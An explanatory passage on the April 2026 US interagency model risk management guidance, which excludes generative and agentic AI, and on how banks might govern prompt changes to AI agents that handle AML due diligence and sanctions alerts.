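Current US guidance on managing models gives banks little direction on compliance agents. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance replaces guidance from 2011 and withdraws a 2021 statement on models used for AML. It covers testing, validation and monitoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. Of the three possible fixes, only the retrained statistical model clearly falls within its scope.

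The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha is just above that size, but the guidance excludes the kind of agents it uses for due diligence and sanctions alerts. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face criticism just for not following it. KPMG points out that supervisors can still act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank that missed launderers because nobody had tested a new prompt could therefore still face action under AML law.

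Banks are still expected to have controls for the tools that the guidance excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a supplier's blog post, quotes a footnote in which the agencies expect a bank's own governance to determine those controls. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the OCC said in a separate report that banks might consider using agents for material financial decisions, but warned of data poisoning and still-developing validation methods. The agencies also planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. In June, The Financial Express reported that US regulators were questioning banks about AI, in writing and in conversation, but had not yet prescribed anything.

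Until they do, a bank that changes an agent's prompt has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. It would be sensible to apply the expectations for statistical models anyway, and to have someone other than the prompt's author check the results. The bank should keep the original alarm, the reviewed cases, the test results and the name of the person who approved the change. An examiner will probably ask for them, and the staff who handle the next alarm will need them.
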